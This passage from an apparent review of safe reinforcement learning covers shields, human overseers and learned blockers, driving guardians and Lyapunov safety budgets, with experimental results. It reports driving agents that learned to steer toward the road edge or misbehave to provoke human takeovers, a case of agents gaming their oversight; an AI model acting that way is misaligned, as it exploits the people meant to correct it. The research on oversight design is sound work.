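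The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the total risk can be much higher. The review describes a task of four steps with a harmless action A and an action B that fails 10% of the time. With a threshold of 10%, the shield allows B at every step, because the agent could always choose A from then on. An agent that chooses B all four times fails with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%. This happens because the formula takes a minimum, which assumes the safest possible behavior after the current action. The shield blocks the worst later mistakes while it is on, but once it is removed, an action with a computed risk of 1% may be far more dangerous, because the policy may follow it with an action that the shield would have blocked.

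The threshold also determines how much danger the agent experiences. In another demonstration from the review, a drone delivered packages in a wind that displaced it 5% of the time. A shield that allowed no risk over 20 steps made it fly around a building. Shields with thresholds of 3% and 5% let it take a shorter route between the buildings. Agents with these shields learned faster and earned more reward than agents with the zero-risk shield or no shield. They also gained experience of flying between buildings, which the zero-risk shield prevented.

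### Removing the shield in two-player Snake

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, used a two-player version of the computer game Snake to test whether an agent can learn to behave safely with a shield of this kind. Each snake moves through corridors and chooses a direction at every crossing. It wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. The shield keeps the agent's snake from running into itself or its opponent. Because the two bodies can lie in a huge number of positions, the program calculates risks while the snake is on its way to the next crossing. Calculating risks 17 steps ahead took less than a second, whereas an earlier shield for a similar task, computed in advance, took about six hours for ten steps.

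The team began with a simple agent that observed only the distance to the next apple. It won 96 of 100 games with its shield on, against 54 for an agent trained without one. This agent could hardly have learned to dodge an opponent that it could not observe, so the more informative tests used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network serves as the critic and receives the whole map. Könighofer and colleagues trained these agents for 270,000 steps with two reward schemes:

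- A conservative agent earned 30 points per apple and 100 for winning by eating, and lost 100 for a defeat or a tie. It learned to stay away from the opponent.
- A reckless agent earned 10 points per apple and 100 for any win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. This made cutting off the opponent attractive.

Each agent was trained in four ways: with no shield, with a plain shield that blocked any action with a risk above 1%, and with two "informed" shields that had thresholds of 1% and 50%. The informed shields also gave the agent a reward of −100 for every blocked action in the current state, including those it did not propose, so the agent learned about these actions without trying them.

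During training, every shielded agent earned more than its unshielded counterpart. The final policies of the reckless agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict 1% shield:

| Training of the reckless agent | Wins without shield | Mean reward without shield | Wins with shield | Mean reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.13 | 913 | 95.97 |
| Plain shield, 1% | 698 | 39.06 | 906 | 93.26 |
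| Informed shield, 1% | 776 | 60.28 | 919 | 97.50 |
| Informed shield, 50% | 741 | 45.05 | 925 | 96.89 |

With the shield on, the four policies are about equally good, since chance alone could produce a spread of 19 wins. With the shield off, the agent trained without one won 94 more games than the next best.

Wins are an indirect measure of safety, because a snake also loses when its opponent finishes its apples first. Könighofer and colleagues also counted collisions, in 1,000 unshielded games after every 10,000 training steps, but plotted them as curves without listing totals. The reckless agent collided least after unshielded training. The conservative agent also collided less after unshielded training than after training with the plain shield or the 50% informed shield, but the 1% informed shield reduced its collisions significantly.

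The win counts give a rough estimate of the reckless agent's final collision numbers. With the shield on, it never lost through a collision, so the wins the shield adds indicate how many games it had lost to collisions without it. That comes to 43 games per 1,000 for the agent trained unshielded, 208 for the one trained with the plain shield, and, for those trained with informed shields, 143 at the 1% threshold and 184 at the 50% threshold. The true number of collisions is probably a little higher, because a snake the shield saves from a collision can still lose the race for apples.

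### Why penalties did not close the gap

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the informed shield's penalties may come too early. An unshielded agent loses 100 points right after the move that causes a crash. The informed shield penalizes moves that could lead to a crash some steps later, which may make it harder for the agent to learn what to avoid.

If this were the main reason, the 50% threshold should have worked better than the 1% threshold, because a move with a 50% risk is usually closer to the crash, but it didn't. The reckless agent won 741 games after training with the 50% threshold and 776 with the 1% threshold, a difference that could be due to chance. For the conservative agent, only the 1% threshold helped much. This is weak evidence against the explanation, though, because the 50% shield also penalizes fewer moves and so gives the agent less information.

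The six-cell example shows that penalties can fail even when they come only one step early. Suppose the shield gives −100 for the blocked move from cell 2 towards the drop. The agent's estimate for that move falls from 7.29 to −100, which removes the effect of aliasing. But a shield can only penalize actions in states that the agent enters, so the agent still has no experience of cell 1. It therefore chooses at random after a slip on the wet floor, and it falls in 2.6% of episodes, as before.

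In Snake, apart from the small risks that the shield tolerates, an agent reaches the positions missing from its training only by first making a move that the shield would have blocked. An informed agent has received a penalty of −100 for such moves, so in some positions the network must have failed to learn the penalty. Early penalties could be one reason. Another could be that neural networks tend to smooth over sharp jumps in value, like the one at the shield's risk threshold. A winning move with a risk of 0.9% keeps its high value, while the same move in a nearly identical position, with a risk of 1.1%, gets −100.

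The coverage gap matters after that first wrong move. A move with a 2% risk is usually harmless if the snake plays well afterwards, which the agent trained unshielded had practised and the shield-trained agents had not. They also needed this skill more often, because with all three shields the reckless agent focused on cutting off its opponent instead of eating apples. That strategy is sensible with a shield, which prevents almost every crash, but without one it repeatedly puts the snake where a single wrong turn is fatal. This may also be why the 1% informed shield worked better for the conservative agent, which kept its distance.

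Researchers could separate these causes by counting how often each policy makes a move that the shield would have blocked and how often such a move ends in a collision. If the informed agents make many of these moves, they have not learned the penalties. If they make few but crash after most of them, the coverage gap is the bigger problem.

### Switching off a shield when rewards are rare

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with the opposite outcome. Its agents cannot observe the full state of the environment. A robot in a maze, for example, may not be able to observe its exact position. The shield therefore tracks every state the agent could be in, given its past actions and observations, and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. This requires knowing which transitions are possible,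 but not how likely they are. The shield also keeps the agent out of states from which it could no longer reach its goal.

The team used six small grid worlds with between 37 and 5,976 states, and computing a shield took less than three minutes for each. The tasks included finding the exit of a maze full of traps, crossing a grid without running out of fuel, and getting past patrolling robots. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, an algorithm that updates the policy after complete episodes. In two of the four versions, the team began removing the shield after 1,000 episodes, either switching it off suddenly or gradually lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of safety violations across the 5,000 episodes, counting at most one per episode and averaged over the six tasks.

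| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

After learning, agents whose shield had been suddenly removed committed about half as many violations as agents that had never had one. Reward curves from Carr and colleagues show that these agents' rewards also stayed higher, and that agents whose shield was switched off gradually received roughly the same rewards as agents that kept it.

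The experience gap still appears in these results. An agent commits no violations while its shield is on, so all 1,867 violations in the sudden version happened in the last 4,000 episodes, nearly one for every two episodes. Carr and colleagues expected this, writing that an agent that suddenly loses its shield will have relied on it too much and must still learn to avoid some unsafe actions. Their agents could learn this because training continued after the shield was switched off, whereas the Snake policies were fixed when they played without a shield.

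A gradual switch-off removes the shield only occasionally at first, so the agent can learn from a few penalties for unsafe actions while most of its episodes still go well. The agent nevertheless committed 27 violations during the switch-off, which rules the method out for catastrophes in the strict sense. Carr and colleagues recommend it for overly cautious shields, where entering a forbidden state is "unfortunate but not safety-critical".

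Shielded training has a lasting advantage largely because the shield helps the agent reach rewards more often, and rewards are rare in these tasks. In the maze, an agent that moves at random without a shield hits a trap after about 12 steps on average, and 95% of its episodes end badly. With a shield, it cannot hit a trap and finds the exit after about 47 steps. In another task, the agent must reach a door before a faster robot catches it. Random movement succeeds about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. REINFORCE makes actions more likely when they occur in episodes with high returns, so an agent that almost never reaches the goal has almost nothing to learn from.

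In the task with patrolling robots, the unshielded agent learned to sit in a corner that the robots could not reach. It lost one point per step, so it averaged −100, while the best policy scores +991. A shield-trained agent has usually reached the goal many times before the shield is removed. It then has to unlearn some unsafe moves, which is easier than discovering the whole route while crashing.

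Carr and colleagues also ran the six tasks with the full state visible, and REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all of them, even without a shield. This suggests that the unshielded agents did badly because the tasks were hard to learn, and that shielding helped mainly by making rewards easier to find. It doesn't suggest that shielded agents learned more about danger.

### Reconciling the two experiments

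In the Snake experiment, the unshielded agent ate apples and crashed often enough to learn from both, and it became a strong player. In the tasks of Carr and colleagues, the unshielded agent often failed to learn the task at all, so a shield-trained agent could do better despite large gaps in its experience.

Carr and colleagues' agents also had more help after the shield was switched off. They kept learning and still received the list of states they might be in, the same information the shield uses to judge their actions. Unlike the reckless Snake agent's task, their tasks did not reward seeking out danger.

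Swapping these conditions would show which of them matter. If continued learning explains the difference, Carr and colleagues' agents should commit many violations when their policies are frozen at episode 1,000 and run without a shield, and the shield-trained Snake agents should catch up with the unshielded one after more training without a shield. If rare rewards explain it, then in a version of Snake where the agent seldom eats an apple or wins, shield-trained agents should do better than unshielded ones even after the shield is removed. Both explanations could be right, since continued learning fills gaps in experience and rare rewards weaken the unshielded agent used for comparison.

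Recent work on formal shields provides little evidence about the gaps they leave in an agent's experience, because it mostly measures agents with their shields on. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces a toolkit for adding shields to standard training software, reports only training curves. In one test, where an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training, so training without a shield does not guarantee safe behavior either. The demonstrations in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also compare training with and without a shield, although the review warns that a shield can slow learning because exploring unsafe states may help an agent generalize.

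*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) defines an agent's performance as the return that the agent and its shield earn together. A policy that would fail without the shield can therefore get a perfect score.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the gap in experience more directly by learning the shield from data the agent collects during training. To improve the shield, the agent sometimes must try actions that the current shield blocks. This makes training somewhat less safe, but it gives the agent experience that a fixed shield would have prevented.

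## Human overseers and blockers trained to imitate them

Nobody has a model of a busy street complete enough for a formal shield, but most people can tell when a car is about to hit something. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) therefore had a person do the shield's job for a few hours, then trained a classifier, called a blocker, to take over.

### From overseer to blocker

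In the first phase, a person watches every frame of a game that runs slowly enough for them to react. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of its usual reward. A log records each state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. After about 4.5 hours, the team pauses the game and trains a neural network on the log to predict the person's decisions. This blocker then oversees the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours of training and is meant to stay on permanently.

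Because missing a catastrophe is far worse than blocking a harmless move, the team chose a low threshold for blocking, which causes many needless blocks but few misses. They raised it only as far as the agent needed to learn the game.

Nothing that happens in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so Saunders and colleagues declared one outcome in each of three games to be unacceptable:

- In Pong, the agent's paddle must not enter a zone near the bottom of the screen. (The normal rules allow this.)
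- In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, the agent must not lose a life on Level 1.

The researchers chose to block only outcomes that a last-moment correction can prevent. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. The overseer therefore needed no skill at the games. The coverage gap also stayed small, since the agent could get very close to danger before the overseer had to step in.

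Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With a human overseer and then a blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths per frame fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001, but that rate would still add up to 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames.

### How agents forget a danger they have learned

Saunders and colleagues also found that the Pong agent, even after mastering the game, tried to enter the forbidden zone about once in 100 episodes, or once in 100,000 frames. Only the blocker kept these attempts from causing a catastrophe. As training continued, the probability that the agent's policy gave to the catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3.

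The agent had once learned to avoid such attempts because it had received many penalties for them. It may have made them again by chance, since its learning algorithm, A3C, draws each action at random from the policy's probabilities and will sometimes pick an unlikely one. It may also have made them because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge while it trains on new data. To separate the two explanations, the team made the agent always take its most probable action, or set the learning rate to zero, which freezes the network, or did both.

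| Choice of action | Network | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Still learning | 0.012 |
| Most probable | Still learning | 0.079 |
| Random | Frozen | 0.003 |
| Most probable | Frozen | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the network was still learning. Freezing the network cut the rate by three quarters, which points to forgetting as the main cause.

A second agent shows what the blocker was preventing. A human overseer blocked its catastrophic actions at first, but afterwards it only received penalties for them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best score the agent could achieve, so causing a catastrophe could never pay. The agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one with no oversight, but its rate levelled off above zero in all three games. It also learned more slowly than the blocked agent and earned less reward. (The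 Space Invaders result is weaker evidence, because the algorithm there capped every reward and penalty at one point.)

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) had already described the mechanism in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. A neural network does not store a separate value for each state, as a table does, so an update for one state can change its estimates for all the others. Once the agent has learned to avoid a dangerous state, it sees too few new examples of that state to keep its estimated value low. The policy can then return to the mistake, and the agent has to experience the catastrophe again to relearn to avoid it.

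A replay buffer slows this process but does not stop it. At the Pong agent's rate of one attempt per 100,000 frames, a buffer of a million transitions would hold about ten attempts. If each update drew 32 transitions at random, only about one update in 3,000 would include an attempt. A larger penalty increases the effect of each example, but only while examples remain in the buffer.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a game simple enough to solve with a single threshold. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and steps left or right by about 0.01 each turn. The reward equals the position, but going past 1 means falling off. Deep Q-learning soon found a good policy. With further training, it collapsed into one that always stepped right, because right is the better move almost everywhere on the hill.

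The remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability $F(s)$ that a catastrophe will follow state $s$ within a set number of steps. The algorithm trains it on equal numbers of safe states and states that came shortly before a catastrophe, and stores the dangerous ones permanently. It then subtracts $\lambda F(s')$ from the estimated value of any action that leads to state $s'$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. On the hill, agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 episodes.

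The fear model has to detect danger early enough for the agent to avoid it. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, some runs failed because the model reacted only in the last five moves, when the agent could no longer keep the pole from falling. Replaying the catastrophes more often, without marking the states that led up to them, did no better than ordinary Q-learning. The method also needs real catastrophes to learn from, so it doesn't suit tasks where a catastrophe must never happen.

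Carr and colleagues' agents learned to avoid most violations because they kept training after their shield was gone. In Pong, however, continued training led to forgetting, which caused the attempts. The zero in the table suggests that a team could avoid this by freezing the policy before removing the blocker, but it would have to choose the moment carefully. A network frozen when the catastrophic action had a probability of 0.3 would be dangerous, even if it had been safe shortly before. A good test result therefore applies only to the exact version of the policy tested.

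Algorithms designed for safety do not necessarily forget less. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (2025) compared agents whose environment changed during training. Agents trained with a standard safe learning algorithm forgot more of their earlier behavior than agents trained with a method for preserving old knowledge, but the second group ignored safety to gain reward. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) found the same conflict between safety and retaining earlier behavior across several safe algorithms. Both papers measured forgetting of whole tasks, which is broader than forgetting a single rare danger.

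### The blocker's own coverage gap

The blocker's training ends before it takes over from the human, so it cannot forget in this way, but it also learns nothing from what happens later. Its training data come from the agent's first few hours of play, and as the agent improves, it reaches states that do not appear in those data.

This did no harm in Pong. The same blocker prevented every catastrophe with agents of different designs, even an agent that the team had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The rule depends only on the paddle's position, so a few examples are enough to teach it.

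Deaths in Road Runner are more varied. An early version of the blocker worked well for most of the training, but after about 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had found a way to die that did not appear in the blocker's training labels. The team spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the labels and retrained the blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

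A gap like this is worse than a random error because the agent tries huge numbers of actions, and if the blocker misses one that earns reward, training makes the agent take it more often. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human overseer back whenever the agent's behavior starts to change, so that the overseer can label the new states the agent reaches.

There are also too few labels to show that a blocker is reliable. The Pong log contained about 120 catastrophic actions. Even if the team had kept them all for testing and the blocker had caught every one, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 2.5% (at 95% confidence). An agent that attempts a catastrophe once in 100,000 frames makes 1,000 attempts in 100 million frames, and a miss rate of 2.5% would let 25 of them through. This calculation also assumes that later attempts resemble those in the log, and in Road Runner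 they did not.

### What the labels cost

Collecting more examples takes human time, which Saunders and colleagues estimate with a simple formula:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to judge one frame, $N$ is the number of catastrophic actions the blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of frames the person has to watch for each such action. In Pong, $t$ was 0.8 seconds, $\rho$ was 166 and $N$ was 120:

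$$C = 0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}.$$

The cost was this low because a beginner attempts catastrophes all the time. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid them and $\rho$ had risen to about 100,000. If the team had started with an agent that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

$$C = 0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9{,}600{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 110 \text{ days}$$

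of watching around the clock, or more than 330 working days of eight hours.

A safer agent makes the blocker harder to train because the person watches mostly harmless frames. An agent that attempts a harmful action only once per 100,000 frames still needs a blocker if the harm must never happen. Dangers that appear late in a task require even more of the person's time. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would need two and a half years without a break to judge them all.

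One way to lower $\rho$ is to collect labels from an agent that deliberately seeks catastrophes while the overseer blocks them. Another is to call the overseer only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar region, but the program that makes the call must then recognize every new danger.

Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, note that human fatigue, slow reactions and cost still limit how long and how widely robots can train under supervision. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a learned program, similar to a blocker, that decides when to intervene, what correction to make and when to hand back control. The program keeps learning alongside the agent, with a person as the final safeguard.

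### Driving with a guardian and then without one

In research on autonomous driving, the overseer usually shows the agent what to do as well as blocking its mistakes. This guardian, either a person or an expert program, takes the wheel when the agent is about to make a serious mistake. Several teams then tested their agents without the guardian on simulated roads not used in training, which is a direct test of deployment without a shield.

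Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, used an expert program as a guardian that took over whenever the agent chose an action the program would have been very unlikely to choose. Agents trained with their method, EGPO, reached their destination without the guardian's help in 85% of test drives, compared with 86% for the guardian. In a small trial on a single map with a human guardian, the figure was 90%. A stricter guardian made the agents worse, which the team attributed to less freedom to explore.

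Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, used a person instead of a program as the safety shield. Training with their method, HACO, took about 50 minutes, and the person drove for 27% of that time. The agent then succeeded alone in 83% of test drives.

Both methods discourage the agent from causing takeovers. When the teams removed this feature, success without the guardian fell to zero, and the agents drove straight for the edge of the road. The reason is a form of action aliasing. During training, swerving towards the edge always leads to a skilled rescue, so it looks like the best move. Suppose that arriving is worth 20 points and that the agent arrives half the time on its own, while the guardian arrives 86% of the time. The agent then earns 10 points on average by driving itself and about 17 by provoking a takeover.

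Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, ran into the same problem when they tried giving a reward of +1 for every step under human control. The agent misbehaved constantly because this kept the person in control. They could not give rejected actions a reward of −1 either, because the usual update needs the state that follows an action, which is unknown for an action that was never taken. Their method, PVP, instead sets the critic's estimate directly, to +1 for the person's action and −1 for the rejected one, and lets ordinary learning spread these values to other states.

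The table compares three of these agents and a fourth, H-DSAC, with two kinds of driver from the same studies: the unguarded agent with the highest success rate, and the human or expert. Each cell gives the success rate and average crashes per drive with no guardian present.

| Method | Guarded agent, driving alone | Best unguarded agent | Human or expert driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 85%, 0.56 | 68%, 8.68 | 86%, 1.26 |
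| HACO | 83%, 0.79 | 82%, 0.73 | 98%, 0.16 |
| PVP | 86%, 0.90 | 82%, 0.73 | 97%, 0.39 |
| H-DSAC | 83%, 0.31 | 77%, 0.47 | 97%, 0.39 |

A crash does not end a drive in these tests, so an agent can hit something and still count as successful. The crash figures therefore matter more for safety than the success rates. Three of the four guarded agents averaged more than one crash per two drives.

The guarded agents were not clearly worse than the unguarded ones, however. The differences in crashes between HACO or PVP and the unguarded agent they were compared with are well within the variation between runs. During training, the agents guarded with HACO, PVP and H-DSAC crashed between 30 and 77 times, while the unguarded agents in the table crashed thousands of times and had at least 20 times as much practice. In two-player Snake, by contrast, agents trained with a shield lost many more games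 without it than an agent trained without one.

The guardian's demonstrations may explain the difference. The agent's training data include the actions a guardian takes to steer out of trouble, so the agent gets examples of how to recover. When the person in the HACO study intervened less often and drove for longer each time, success fell from 83% to 40%, although the team ran this test only once. The agents also pick up the guardian's habits. People usually rescued the car by slowing down, and HACO's agents learned to drive slowly and give way too often.

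These results depend heavily on the person and the setup. When the PVP team reran HACO with a keyboard instead of a steering wheel, the agent succeeded in only 14% of drives. The agent can also forget what it learned from human takeovers, because they become rare as it improves. PVP therefore draws half of every training batch from the human demonstrations. Without this rule, success in a second simulator fell from 73% to 33%.

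A human overseer can also leave a gap in the training data by intervening too early. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, point out that the overseer's corrections then come from safe states, while the agent will reach riskier ones when it acts alone. At each takeover, their method predicts the states that the agent's rejected action would have led to over the next few steps, and trains the agent to prefer the overseer's action in those states too.

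After 10,000 steps with a human guardian, their agent succeeded alone in 76% of drives, compared with 1% to 46% for earlier methods. Part of this advantage is faster learning, since PVP reached 46% here but 86% in its own study with four times as many steps. Varying the number of predicted steps gives better evidence about the gap in experience. Success rose as the team extended the prediction from two steps to four, but fell when they extended it much further, because the person's action no longer suited states that far ahead.

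Some recent systems keep their safeguards active after deployment. In *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026) report 85% success for a car whose shield corrects risky actions and whose human driver can always take over. That figure describes the whole system, so it can't be compared with those in the table.

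Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, also trained H-DSAC in a real vehicle on university campus roads for 100,000 steps, with a person ready to take the wheel. Takeovers became less frequent over the first 40,000 steps, then jumped at about 50,000, when the vehicle began to meet pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. By 80,000 steps it completed the training route without help, and it later handled obstacles and a busy intersection on a second route. The paper gives no crash rate for these drives. The jump in takeovers shows that a low intervention rate is weak evidence of how an agent will handle situations it has not yet met.

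## Lyapunov constraints and safety budgets

Agents learning to drive still crashed during training, even with a person ready to take the wheel. A designer who can tolerate some failures can give the agent a budget for them in advance. The agent may take any action as long as its average number of failures stays within the budget. Some dangerous actions therefore go ahead, and the agent learns their consequences, which a shield would have kept it from experiencing.

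### A budget instead of a ban

The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a constraint cost $c(s) \ge 0$ to the ordinary model, for instance 1 for every collision, and a budget $d_0$. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those that satisfy

$$D_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c(s_t)\right] \le d_0,$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. The constraint limits an average over many episodes, so single episodes can go over it. Suppose a delivery robot passes ten junctions per trip. At each one it can take a detour, which is always safe, or a shortcut, where it bumps into something 20% of the time. If it takes half the shortcuts, it averages $10 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 1$ bump per trip, which satisfies a budget of 1. It still has a bump on 65% of its trips and three or more on 7% of them.

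A ban on failure requires the probability of any cost to be zero. Since costs cannot be negative, a budget of zero imposes the same ban. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) argues that this is the right requirement where every cost is a catastrophe, because no number of catastrophes is acceptable. A designer can also limit the chance of failing at least once. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) does this by adding a marker to the state that records whether the agent has entered a hazard, and assigning a cost only to the first entry. A budget of 0.01 then permits a failure in one episode out of 100.

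The usual way to meet a budget is the Lagrangian method, which subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and adjusts that multiple during training. The final policy should satisfy the budget, but earlier policies may not, and they can cause damage when training runs on a real robot.

### A condition for every state

Chow and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay within the budget. The budget covers a whole episode, but the agent chooses one action at a time, so the researchers used a Lyapunov function to connect the two. In control engineering, a Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that, much like energy, falls as the system settles down. Here, that number is an upper limit on the cost still to come.

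The method needs a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that already meets the budget, such as one that only tries to avoid costs. The baseline leaves $d_0 - D_{\pi_B}(s_0)$ of the budget unspent. The method distributes this remainder over the states as slack $\epsilon(s)$ and defines

$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(c(s_t) + \epsilon(s_t)\big) \,\Big|\, \pi_B,\ \text{starting from } s\right].$$

This is the baseline's expected future cost plus all the slack it would collect on the way. The slack must be small enough that $L(s_0) \le d_0$. A new policy $\pi$ is then acceptable if, in every state,

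$$\sum_a \big(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_B(a \mid s)\big)\, Q_L(s,a) \;\le\; \epsilon(s).$$

The term in brackets is the change in how often the agent takes action $a$. $Q_L(s,a)$ is the value of $L$ if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows the baseline afterwards. The left side is the extra cost of departing from the baseline in this state, and the right side is the slack available. If the extra cost stays within the slack in every state, the episode stays within $d_0$. The condition is linear in the action probabilities, so a linear program can find the best policy that satisfies it.

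Suppose the delivery robot's baseline takes 10% of the shortcuts and the budget is 1 bump per trip. The baseline averages 0.2 bumps, which leaves 0.8 unspent, or 0.08 for each of the ten junctions. Taking the shortcut costs 0.2 bumps more than the detour, and everything after the junction is the same either way. If the new policy takes the shortcut with probability $p$, the condition becomes

$$(p - 0.1) \times 0.2 \le 0.08, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \le 0.5.$$

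At $p = 0.5$ the robot averages exactly 1 bump per trip. This policy becomes the next baseline, and because it uses the whole safety budget, later updates can't increase the average number of bumps.

Chow and colleagues prove that each update keeps the policy within the budget and never worsens its performance. They do not guarantee that the updates reach the best policy unless the baseline is already close to it. The proofs assume that the algorithm can calculate $L$ exactly, which requires a known model of the environment.

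They tested the method on a grid of 625 cells where a vehicle had to reach a goal in few moves, and each time it was on an obstacle counted as 1 against the safety budget. With a known model, the version that follows the steps above performed well and stayed within the budget at every obstacle density. The Lagrangian method began to exceed the budget as obstacles became more common.

When the agents had to learn without a model, Chow and colleagues started them from a randomised policy, so the guarantee did not apply at first. Once an agent found a policy within the budget (1 or 5 obstacle hits per episode), all its later policies stayed within it. These agents therefore learned the consequences of hitting obstacles by hitting them, as an unshielded agent would.

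### Correcting the network or correcting its actions

A robot with continuous speeds and positions has infinitely many states, so no program can check the condition in each one. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) offers two ways to address this problem.

Parameter projection corrects the update to the policy's neural network. After each batch of experience, the algorithm computes an update that would improve the return, then adjusts it so that the new policy meets the Lyapunov condition. It checks the condition only on average over the states in the batch. With the slack that Chow and colleagues use in practice, this averaged condition is the same constraint as in constrained policy optimization (CPO), an earlier method.

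The other variant adds a safety layer to the network's output. The layer replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies the condition in the current state. If $g$ is the rate at which expected cost rises as the action changes, the executed action is

$$a = \pi_\theta(s) - \lambda g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g^{\top}\big(\pi_\theta(s) - \pi_B(s)\big) - \epsilon}{g^{\top} g}\right).$$

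Suppose the baseline drives at 0.5 m/s, the network outputs 1.5 m/s, each extra m/s adds 0.2 to the expected cost, and the slack is 0.1. Then $\lambda = (0.2 - 0.1)/0.04 = 2.5$, and the robot drives at $1.5 - 2.5 \times 0.2 = 1$ m/s. This layer is effectively a safety filter. Because it is the last layer of the policy, it can also block part of the learning gradient.

The choice between the variants decides whether there is anything to remove at deployment. Parameter projection does its work between batches. The agent executes its own actions throughout training, so action aliasing does not arise, and the finished network runs by itself. With a safety layer, the policy that met the budget is the network and the layer together. Removing the layer would leave a network whose proposals the layer may have been correcting all along, which is the situation of any agent trained behind a filter.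 (The appendix's pseudo-code adds the same action correction to parameter projection as well. Anyone who reuses that code should check whether the network really ran alone.)

Keeping the layer is also awkward, because it compares each proposal with the action of the previous safe policy, which has its own layer that refers to the policy before it. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, point out that a program would have to store every earlier policy. Training a plain network to imitate the policy and its layer after each update avoids this, but when Sikchi and colleagues tried it, the copying introduced errors that led to frequent violations. This suggests that building a shield's corrections into a network is difficult even when the network can train on states the shielded policy has visited.

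Chow and colleagues tested both variants on simulated robots. One task rewarded a two-legged robot for running but assigned a cost of 1 to every step above a speed limit, with a budget of 50 per 200-step episode. In another, the robot collected apples among eight bombs. Both variants soon brought the cost below the budget, whereas the Lagrangian method's cost fluctuated around it. The safety layer often learned faster and exceeded the budget less.

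The budgets depended on the learning algorithm. In the task with bombs, agents trained with DDPG had a budget of four bombs per episode, and those trained with PPO had two. Chow and colleagues note that PPO could meet lower limits. Wagner and colleagues object to positive budgets partly for this reason, because the number becomes a setting to tune instead of a statement of how much harm is acceptable.

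In a harder task, a robot with noisy sensors had to drive through an office building while keeping the total energy of its collisions within a budget. Every method, including both Lyapunov variants, ended training above the budget. Chow and colleagues blame errors in the learned estimates, randomness in the task and a budget that was too strict. They then tested the policies in a simulated building several times larger, with goals up to 15 metres away instead of 10. All the policies reached distant goals less often, but the two Lyapunov variants succeeded more often than the others and with less collision energy.

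The team also ran the safety-layer policy on a real robot, which drove 500 metres through an office and avoided people and furniture. In several places where it found no clear path, it stopped instead of squeezing past. The robot wobbled, which it had never done in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor. The simulator did not include wheel slip, so this small coverage gap came from the simulator and not from blocking.

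### Certifying a region and widening it

Another family of methods uses Lyapunov functions for their original purpose, showing that a system returns to rest. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defines safety by a policy's region of attraction. This is a set of states from which the policy always brings the system back to its target, such as a pendulum balanced upright, without leaving the set.

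A bowl is a useful picture. The Lyapunov function $v(s)$ is the height of each point above the bottom, where the target lies. If the policy moves the system downhill from every point below some height $c$, the system can never climb above $c$ and must end up at the bottom. To certify the region, a program therefore only has to check single steps:

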